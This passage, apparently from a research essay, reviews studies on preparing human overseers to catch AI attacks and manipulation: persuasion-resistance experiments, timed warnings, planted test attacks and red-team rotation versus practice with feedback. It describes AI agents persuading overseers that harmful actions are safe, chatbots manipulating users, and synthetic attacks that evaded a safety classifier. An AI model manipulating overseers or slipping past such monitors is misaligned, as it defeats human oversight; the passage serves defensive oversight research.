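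Other results are less encouraging. An earlier study tested seven remedies for missed targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting targets among breast scans did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each scan. A company could also give risky transcripts to a second reader.

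### Preparing people for persuasive AI

An AI agent could also try to persuade its overseer that a harmful action is safe. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of preparation that includes producing persuasive content. About half of the 274 American participants spent around 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training. They mostly chose between outputs, but in one stage they produced persuasive messages about losing weight. The others watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that either asked for a charity donation, tried to get money by any means, or promoted particular hotels.

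The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among the players than among those who watched the video (95% interval 1% to 66%). If half of the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. The video group didn't see the same examples of persuasion, so the experiment can't show whether producing messages helped. The players were also less likely to donate to the charity, which suggests some of the effect was general resistance. No later test checked whether the effect lasted.

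A warning alone can also have a large effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% without significantly reducing trust in AI generally. But all the chatbots were trying to persuade, so the warnings may have made people more resistant to good arguments as well as misleading ones.

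When people are warned may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. Explaining the manipulation techniques beforehand did not significantly reduce how often people chose what the chatbot steered them towards. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced that rate from 71.7% to 53.7%, although a version that also required a written response had no significant effect.

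Even so, 80% of the participants never flagged any manipulation. The successful warning helped people resist manipulation but didn't noticeably increase how often they flagged it. Resistance may be enough for someone planning a trip, but an overseer also needs to report the attack so that others can deal with it.

### Red-team work or practice with feedback

The evidence favours giving overseers practice at detecting attacks over rotating them through red-team work for the same number of hours. Sorting headlines with feedback improved discrimination, at least briefly, while staff who wrote phishing emails reported no more attacks than staff who only discussed them. Practice can also include harmless transcripts that look suspicious, so that people learn when not to raise an alarm. Red-teamers spend most of their time on attacks and may learn little about unusual but harmless behaviour.

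A company still has reasons to rotate some overseers into red-teaming. Practice helps most with attacks that resemble the practice examples, so the company needs a steady supply of new examples, and people who know the oversight system well may be good at finding its gaps. A change of task might also help against the kind of decline Anthropic saw over long sessions, though the study didn't test this. These benefits don't depend on red-teamers getting better at detecting attacks, and the company could get most of them by rotating only a few people.

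People can learn from attacks that someone else wrote. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to test Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

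A few red-teamers, or an AI model trained to attack, could write attacks for all the overseers to practise on. The company could also plant some of these attacks in the overseers' ordinary work. Anthropic's study shows how to do this safely for approvals. It changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command never ran it.

The company could also use planted attacks to test whether the training was working, provided it counted false alarms on harmless items and kept some kinds of attack out of the practice sessions. It would need to plant many attacks, because if an overseer caught about 75% of only 50, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way.

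A company could use the same system to test whether writing attacks adds anything, by randomly assigning half its overseers to write attacks and half to a matched-exposure control. With 40 overseers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, much larger than the benefits found for headline training. Several companies would have to run the same experiment and pool their results to detect a realistic benefit.
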